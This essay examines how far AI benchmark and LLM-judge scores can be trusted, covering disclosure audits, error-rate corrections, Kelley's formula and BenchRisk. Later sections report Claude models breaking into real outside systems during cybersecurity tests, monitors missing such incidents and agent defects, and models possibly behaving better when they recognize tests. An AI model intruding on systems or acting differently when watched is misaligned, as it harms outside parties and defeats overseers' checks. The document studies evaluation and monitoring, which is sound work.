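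An evaluator could follow all this advice without ever rewording a prompt to see whether the score changes, or having the judge grade the same answer twice. Repeated trials don't show whether the judge would grade the same answer the same way, because each trial produces a new answer. Norman and colleagues' stricter protocol for LLM judges includes repeat grading and swapping the order of answers.

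The network also does not specify a size for the representative sample. If 6% of the company's answers are unsafe, a sample of 100 contains about six violations. A judge that catches four of the six has a detection rate of 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 90%. The company could truthfully report that it had validated its judge and still know very little about how many violations the judge misses.

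The company's benchmark falls outside the guide, which the network limits largely to tests of capability. The guide excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, tests of how models tend to behave, and evaluations of agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and both internal and external validity, but developers choose whether to sign the code.

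### What evaluators disclose now

In June 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues in the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, published *Evaluation Cards*, which measured how much of this information reaches the public. Their audit covered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether each came with the minimum settings needed to run it again. For an ordinary benchmark, these were only the temperature and the maximum output length. Agent benchmarks also needed details of the software, the plan and the limits of the run.

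At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The audit used leaderboards, shared databases and community contributions, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer gave it only in a technical paper. Some providers no longer let users set a temperature, in which case the report should say so. The audit was lenient in other respects, since a result could pass without any information about the random seed, the hardware or the judge.

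In 180 cases where a developer and an independent evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the independent records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings, so few results had been checked by anyone else. Where several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, and a reader can't tell which ones without the settings.

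Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields, including its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had the equivalent of three fields filled in. None had a link to a preregistered plan, which would let readers confirm that the evaluator had set the pass marks in advance. Benchmark names can also be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller benchmark.

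### Verdicts on individual items

Suppose two chatbots answer the same 500 requests, and one scores two points higher. Perhaps only the higher-scoring chatbot was safe on 12 requests, and only the other was safe on two. Chance rarely produces such an uneven split, as in the comparison of the company's old and new judges. But the gap would also be two points if only the higher-scoring chatbot was safe on 40 requests and only the other was safe on 30, and a split like that would occur by chance about 28% of the time. A reader who has only the two total scores can't tell which case occurred.

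Item-level results also help to find faulty questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation depends on releasing these results. They compare a benchmark's overall score to an exam average published without evidence that each question worked. Testing companies check each question by calculating how many people answer it correctly and whether those people also do well on the rest of the test. Jiang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using item-level results from HELM, a public leaderboard of language models.

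If the five strongest of ten models get a question wrong and the five weakest get it right, the answer key may well be wrong, and someone has to read the question to find out. Such faults can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from a detailed audit, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, were broken.

If the test items are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and raise later scores without improving the model. One solution is to keep the test private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

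An evaluator can also publish each item's number, category and verdicts but withhold its text. Readers can then compare two models item by item and identify suspicious questions, although they need the text to find out what is wrong with them. For a safety benchmark, withholding the text avoids publishing hazardous answers.

Verdicts can reveal a secret answer key when the questions are public. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a developer could submit "A" for every question, then "B", then "C", and work out the entire key from the three sets of verdicts. The organizers should limit the number of submissions or release the verdicts only after they retire the questions.

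### Checklists without substance

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for reporting on LLM judges. Its five cards contain 45 questions about the context, the grading criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Several cover items in the table, such as the judge's version, the date of access and unaveraged results. Another is about what made the team stop adjusting the judge. If the team kept revising the instruction until the judge passed, an honest answer would reveal it.

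The template also includes the question "Have you tested your LLJ for reliability?", where "LLJ" means an LLM used as a judge. A team that regraded ten answers could truthfully reply "yes". Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their own completeness score has a similar limit, because it does not measure rigour. A benchmark could have all 28 fields filled in and still use a judge that misses half the violations.

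Asking for numbers and files makes it harder for a company to comply in name only. If the company publishes every verdict from both gradings, anyone can recalculate the repeat agreement, or choose a different statistic if the company's choice looks flattering. Detailed records also help people find out why two results differ. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a team that reran models on HELM tasks and converted its own and the official results to a shared format. The scores mostly agreed, and the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure.

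The files should include the judge's complete replies, because a provider may withdraw the judge, as happened during Sunkavalli's study.

Another drawback of long forms is that few people complete them. Reuel and colleagues point out that manual checklists duplicate work and have had little uptake. Their tool automatically collects information from existing records and shows readers what is missing. A team can do much the same by having its evaluation software save the configuration and date with every run.

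### A minimum report for a small team

The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with small budgets should put first. Much of the table costs almost nothing, because the configuration, dates, unreadable replies and item-level verdicts are already in the logs. Writing down the pass marks before the test takes a few minutes. The remaining items require extra gradings, and a small team with 500 saved answers could begin with these:

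| Check | Extra gradings |
|---|---|
| Grade all the saved answers a second time | 500 |
| Grade them under two rewordings of the rubric | 1,000 |
| Grade them with headings and bullet points removed | 500 |
| Grade 100 planted violations and 200 verified safe answers | 300 |
| Total | 2,300 |

The whole set would cost 54 cents at the price Messing paid per grading, or $54 with a judge a hundred times as expensive. Expert time is the larger expense. If an expert needs two minutes per answer to confirm that the planted violations are unsafe and the safe answers are safe, the 300 answers in the last check would take ten hours.

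The team can leave out panels of judges and large numbers of wordings if it limits its conclusions to the judge and wordings it used. It should keep the planted violations, because the other three checks can't show whether the judge recognizes an unsafe answer. A team with no reference labels should write that the judge graded 96% of the answers safe, not that 96% were safe.

Even a small set of violations can be enough to reject a poor judge. If the company had planted only 30 violations and its judge had detected 18, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 42% to 75%. The company needs at least 80%, so an hour of an expert's time would have been enough to show that this judge was unsuitable.

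## How much a failed test should lower trust in a decision

A customer who reads the company's full report learns that the judge graded 96% of the chatbot's answers safe. The customer also learns that the judge missed 40% of planted violations and wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers. How far should the 96% still influence the decision to buy? The argument for discounting it goes like this:

1. A score matters to a decision only as evidence for or against a claim, such as "at least 95% of this chatbot's answers are safe".
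2. The weight of that evidence depends on how differently the evaluator behaves when the claim is true and when it is false.
3. A failed test shows that this difference is small, or that nobody knows how large it is.
4. So the score should move the decision less than it would if the evaluator had passed.

The second premise is Bayes's rule, which says how a result should change the odds that a claim is true:

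odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

Suppose the customer considers only two possibilities: the chatbot is 97% safe, which satisfies the rule, or 93% safe, which breaks it. A perfect judge would be 26 times as likely to flag exactly 20 of the 500 answers in the first case as in the second, so a 96% score from that judge would be good evidence for the chatbot. The company's judge would flag about 2.8% of answers on average in the first case and 5.1% in the second. The observed 4% is roughly halfway between these rates, and 20 flags are 1.7 times as likely if the chatbot breaks the rule, so the same score from this judge is slight evidence against the chatbot.

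The third premise is the weakest, because some failed tests have little to do with the decision. Zhu and Zhang's judge failed on complete rankings but repeated its top choice in 95% of cases, so someone who uses only the top choice has much less reason to discount it. The first premise also has exceptions, because a fixed threshold can be useful for stopping managers from arguing over every release, even when the score behind it is poor evidence.

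After a failed test, the score counts for less, so the decision depends more on other evidence and on how bad each mistake would be. The failure doesn't show that the chatbot is unsafe or that the customer should refuse it.

### Failed tests and missing tests

An evaluator that has failed a test and one that nobody has tested both deserve less trust. But a customer who knows a poor evaluator's error rates can often correct for them, which isn't possible with an untested one.

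Suppose the customer thinks an untested judge is equally likely to be perfect or to be as poor as the company's. If the customer averages over both possibilities, 480 safe verdicts out of 500 favour the 97% chatbot over the 93% one by only about 1.5 to 1, so the untested score hardly changes the odds.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the US president, reviewed forensic methods in which an examiner decides whether two samples come from the same source. PCAST wanted studies in which examiners judged many samples whose true source the researchers knew. For firearms, it found only one suitably designed study. In that study, examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 66 conclusive comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, and the rate could plausibly have been as high as 1 in 46. At the 1 in 66 rate,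 a reported match would multiply the odds that two cases came from the same gun by at most about 66, even if examiners recognized every true match.

Bite-mark analysis failed when tested, because examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST found no suitable studies testing whether examiners can match a shoeprint to one particular shoe. It treated neither method as scientifically established, and wrote that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike is "scientifically meaningless". The US Attorney General declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit.

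PCAST's wording is too strong as a statement about evidence. An unmeasured likelihood ratio isn't necessarily 1, and a shoeprint of the wrong size does rule out a shoe. The wording is easier to defend as a rule for courts, because jurors can't work out the right discount and the prosecution's side is better able than the defendant to pay for the studies.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, who can regrade 500 answers for very little money. But at present it would usually be unfair to assume that a developer who publishes no repeat test must have failed one. Reuel and colleagues' audit showed that leaving things out is normal practice, so an omission tells us little about any one developer.

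BenchRisk, a scoring system for benchmarks, starts from the worst case when evidence is missing. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision. Each has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and the benchmark earns points for precautions that lower either number. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.80 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

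The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. The safety benchmark AILuminate averaged 74, and its lowest score was 51. MMLU averaged 40, and its lowest score was 11. Every benchmark had significant risk on at least one dimension.

Starting from the worst case is sensible for a buyer, but it gives an undocumented precaution the same score as an absent one. The severities and likelihoods are expert guesses. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was only 0.53 on a version of kappa for several raters. At least one BenchRisk author also helped to create AILuminate. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask than as a source of probabilities. A score of 74 doesn't mean that a result has a 74% chance of being right, so nobody can put it into Bayes's rule.

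### Kelley's formula for a noisy score

When an evaluator's problem is random error, a formula that the American psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s gives the size of the discount:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

Suppose comparable chatbots average 93% on the company's benchmark, and the benchmark's reliability across them is 0.90. The estimate for the company's chatbot is 0.90 × 96 + 0.10 × 93, or 95.7%. With a reliability of 0.60, it is 94.8%, which is below the threshold. At a reliability of zero, the estimate is the group average, so testing the company's chatbot adds no information.

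The estimate moves towards the average because a high score is more likely than a low one to have benefited from luck. This matters most when a developer tests many versions and picks the one with the highest score.

Zhu objected that reliability coefficients depend on how much the graded material differs, but this dependence is useful in Kelley's formula. If comparable chatbots hardly differ in safety, a score well above the rest is probably a fluke, and the low coefficient pulls it back toward the group average.

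Choosing the group is difficult. The company's earlier chatbots may be a poor guide to one built in a new way, and a different group would give a different estimate. Two competitors with identical scores would also get different estimates if one had a worse history. That's reasonable in a private forecast but hard to justify in a rule that applies to both. The formula also doesn't correct for a shared bias. If the judge is too lenient to every chatbot, both the 96% and the 93% are too high.

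### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The company's earlier correction for its judge's error rates comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, derives it from the two ways in which an answer can get flagged:

flagged share = detection rate × unsafe share + false-alarm rate × (1 − unsafe share).

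Solving for the unsafe share gives the formula that turned the company's 4% flagged into about 5.1% unsafe, and its 96% score into 94.9%. With these error rates, missed violations and false alarms cancel when 2.4% of answers are unsafe. The judge's score is too high if the unsafe share is above that and too low if it is below, so that even a flawless chatbot would score only 99%.

The corrected figure doesn't settle whether the chatbot meets the 95% rule, which allows at most 5% of answers to be unsafe. The company measured the detection rate on only 100 planted violations, and the confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.69. If the true rate is 0.50, 6.1% of answers are unsafe, but if it is 0.69, 4.4% are.

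That range leaves out two other sources of uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three. Write p for the flagged share among n answers, u for the corrected unsafe share, d for the detection rate measured on m₁ unsafe answers, and f for the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ safe ones. Then

variance of u = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − u)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + u² × d(1 − d)/m₁] ÷ (d − f)².

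With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the company's 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99% safe. A little over half of the variance comes from having only 500 requests, and about 43% comes from the false-alarm rate. The detection rate contributes only 4%, because it affects only the few answers that are unsafe. To narrow the interval, the company should label more safe answers before it plants more violations.

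Dividing by d − f magnifies errors, and a poor judge magnifies them more. Here, each point of error in the flagged share becomes 1.7 points in the result. With a detection rate of 0.20, it would become more than five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together. Having too few labels also makes it unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction in a study of whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study had only three labelled examples of non-existent items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

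The interval also assumes that the error rates are the same in real use as in the test. The planted set can contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic does, because each rate is calculated from only safe or only unsafe answers. But the planted violations have to be about as hard to detect as real ones. If real violations are mostly subtle and the detection rate in use is 0.31, as in the earlier example, the same 4% flagged implies that 10% of answers are unsafe. This difference could change the estimate more than all the sampling error in the detection rate, and the formula doesn't account for it.

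### What an alarm and an all-clear are worth

The two error rates also determine how much to trust a verdict on one answer. The judge flags 60% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones, so an unsafe verdict multiplies the odds of a violation by 60. It passes 40% of unsafe answers and 99% of safe ones, so a safe verdict multiplies the odds by only about 0.4.

If 5.1% of answers are unsafe, about 76% of the answers the judge flags are real violations, and about 2.1% of the answers it passes are still unsafe. About 15 of the 20 flagged answers would then be real violations, as would about ten of the 480 answers judged safe. The judge's flags deserve much more weight than its safe verdicts.

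However, the factor of 60 for an alarm is uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from two mistakes in 200 answers. Across that rate's confidence interval, the factor ranges from about 17 to 200. The weakness of a safe verdict is more certain, since its factor stays between about 0.3 and 0.5 across the confidence interval for the detection rate.

Repeated safe verdicts from the same judge aren't much stronger evidence of safety than a single one. Ten safe verdicts would divide the odds of a violation by about 9,000 if they were independent, but a judge that doesn't recognize a kind of harm will probably miss it in all ten runs.

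An absence of alarms can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't help here, because its estimate is never above zero when there are no flags.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a more serious example. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and announced three. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

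The second all-clear is much better evidence than the first, because it covers far more material and includes a check on known cases. But finding all four known incidents is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The researchers also already knew what those incidents looked like, so the scan may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer's safety case for the most serious risks often depends on a finding that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one such finding for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct. But they weren't confident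 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These two opinions are consistent. If the methods would probably have given a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result is weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve, and the same conclusion will then have less support.

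Such methods can fail because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions.

METR had raised a similar problem in March, in its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It said its confidence depended partly on evidence from outside the assessment, because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

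Whether that's enough depends on how precise the claim is. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Broad evidence can support the claim that risk is low without showing whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. Similarly, the company's chatbot is almost certainly more than 80% safe, but it may or may not be 95% safe.

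### Averages, and decisions about single answers

Because a benchmark reports an average, errors in single verdicts can cancel. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, and the overall rate was only 4 points off. A large difference can also be real despite many judging errors. The study argues that even a judge that errs on a quarter of items can't by itself create a gap as large as that between 93.8% and 48.9%.

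The objection holds for comparisons of that kind if the judge treats both sides alike. The objection fails more often for a fixed threshold, because random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts don't cancel when one verdict is rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe and the judge gets 3% of all verdicts wrong at random, it will report about 7.7% unsafe, because it has far more safe answers to get wrong. More requests will make that figure more precise but won't correct the error.

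Averages are also a poor guide to how well a judge chooses between answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each request gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

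The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between requests. Some requests got poor answers from every model, and the judge gave those answers low scores, but that doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to one request. Within a request, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge scores them all the same, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

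Part of the problem was how the judge gave its verdict. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, ties almost disappeared, and on the same pairs the gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% of the maximum possible. Some very easy pairs inflated both figures. Landesberg notes that an overall correlation can still be a suitable check when only comparing models' averages over many requests. The discount therefore depends on how the score is used, and may be small for ranking models but large for picking answers with the same judge.

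### Human graders and the cost of having no score

Holding an LLM judge to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar examination answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. This isn't typical, because it was the widest disagreement among the contested answers. The examiners also read the rubric differently on a point that the regulations left open, and a judge chosen for its agreement with the panel's average would tend to adopt the majority's reading.

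Human error also affects the tests of the judge. The company's false-alarm rate comes from two answers that experts called safe and the judge flagged. If the experts were wrong about both, the judge made no false alarms, and the corrected unsafe share rises from 5.1% to 6.7%.

This objection succeeds against anyone who demands near-perfect agreement with people, or who treats one expert's verdict as the truth. It also supports testing people in the same way, as PCAST asked for forensic examiners. But it doesn't give the judge's score any more weight, because a likelihood ratio of 0.4 is the same however badly people would have done.

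A related objection is that the alternative to a poor measurement may be no measurement. McGregor and colleagues observe that only a benchmark nobody uses is completely reliable. Someone who knows a judge's error rates and allows for them will, on average, decide at least as well with its score as without it, so a failed test is seldom a reason to discard a score. The danger is that people take the score at face value. Anyone who did so with "no defects flagged" would have concluded that the batch had no defects, when it contained 23.

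But there is often a third option, which is to skip the judge and have experts grade the chatbot's answers directly. For a single release, this would have worked better for the company, which had experts check 300 answers to test its judge. If they had instead graded 300 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot, the margin of error at 5.1% unsafe would have been about 2.5 points, compared with about 4.2 for the corrected judge. The company also wouldn't have needed to assume anything about planted violations.

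Using the judge makes more sense if the company releases a new chatbot every month, because it can reuse the judge's measured error rates each time, whereas a human evaluation needs 300 new labels. Reusing the error rates works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on each new chatbot, so the company would still have to check some fresh answers.

### Do strict gates favour easy tasks?

If evaluators must pass reliability tests before anyone acts on their scores, benchmark designers have a reason to choose tasks that are easy to score. A multiple-choice quiz about safety rules will pass a repeat test almost automatically, while a realistic conversation with a distressed user probably won't, even though it's much closer to what the customer cares about.

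BenchRisk shows how this incentive can arise. According to McGregor and colleagues, any benchmark could score highly by limiting its stated scope to what its prompts cover. Two of the three precautions they list against a poor evaluator make marking easier, for instance by requiring an exact answer. Benchmarks also earn credit for keeping their questions private, which makes the benchmarks harder for outsiders to check. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such precautions can make a benchmark less useful for research, and they don't want every benchmark to adopt them.

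A benchmark that is easy to mark can still score poorly for consistency. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that a script can mark, and it got only 36 out of 100. AILuminate uses LLM judges on open-ended answers and got 81.

This is the strongest of the four objections to fixed gates. It is weaker against discounting, which applies to the whole path from the claim to the score. Suppose the customer wants to know whether the chatbot is safe with the public, and a 97% safe chatbot and a 93% safe one would both get full marks on the quiz. Full marks are then equally likely from either chatbot, a likelihood ratio of 1, so the quiz is useless for this decision, however repeatable its scores are. The realistic test might deserve a heavy discount and still be better evidence. A regulator that sets a pass mark for reliability should therefore also require evidence that the tasks resemble the intended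 use.
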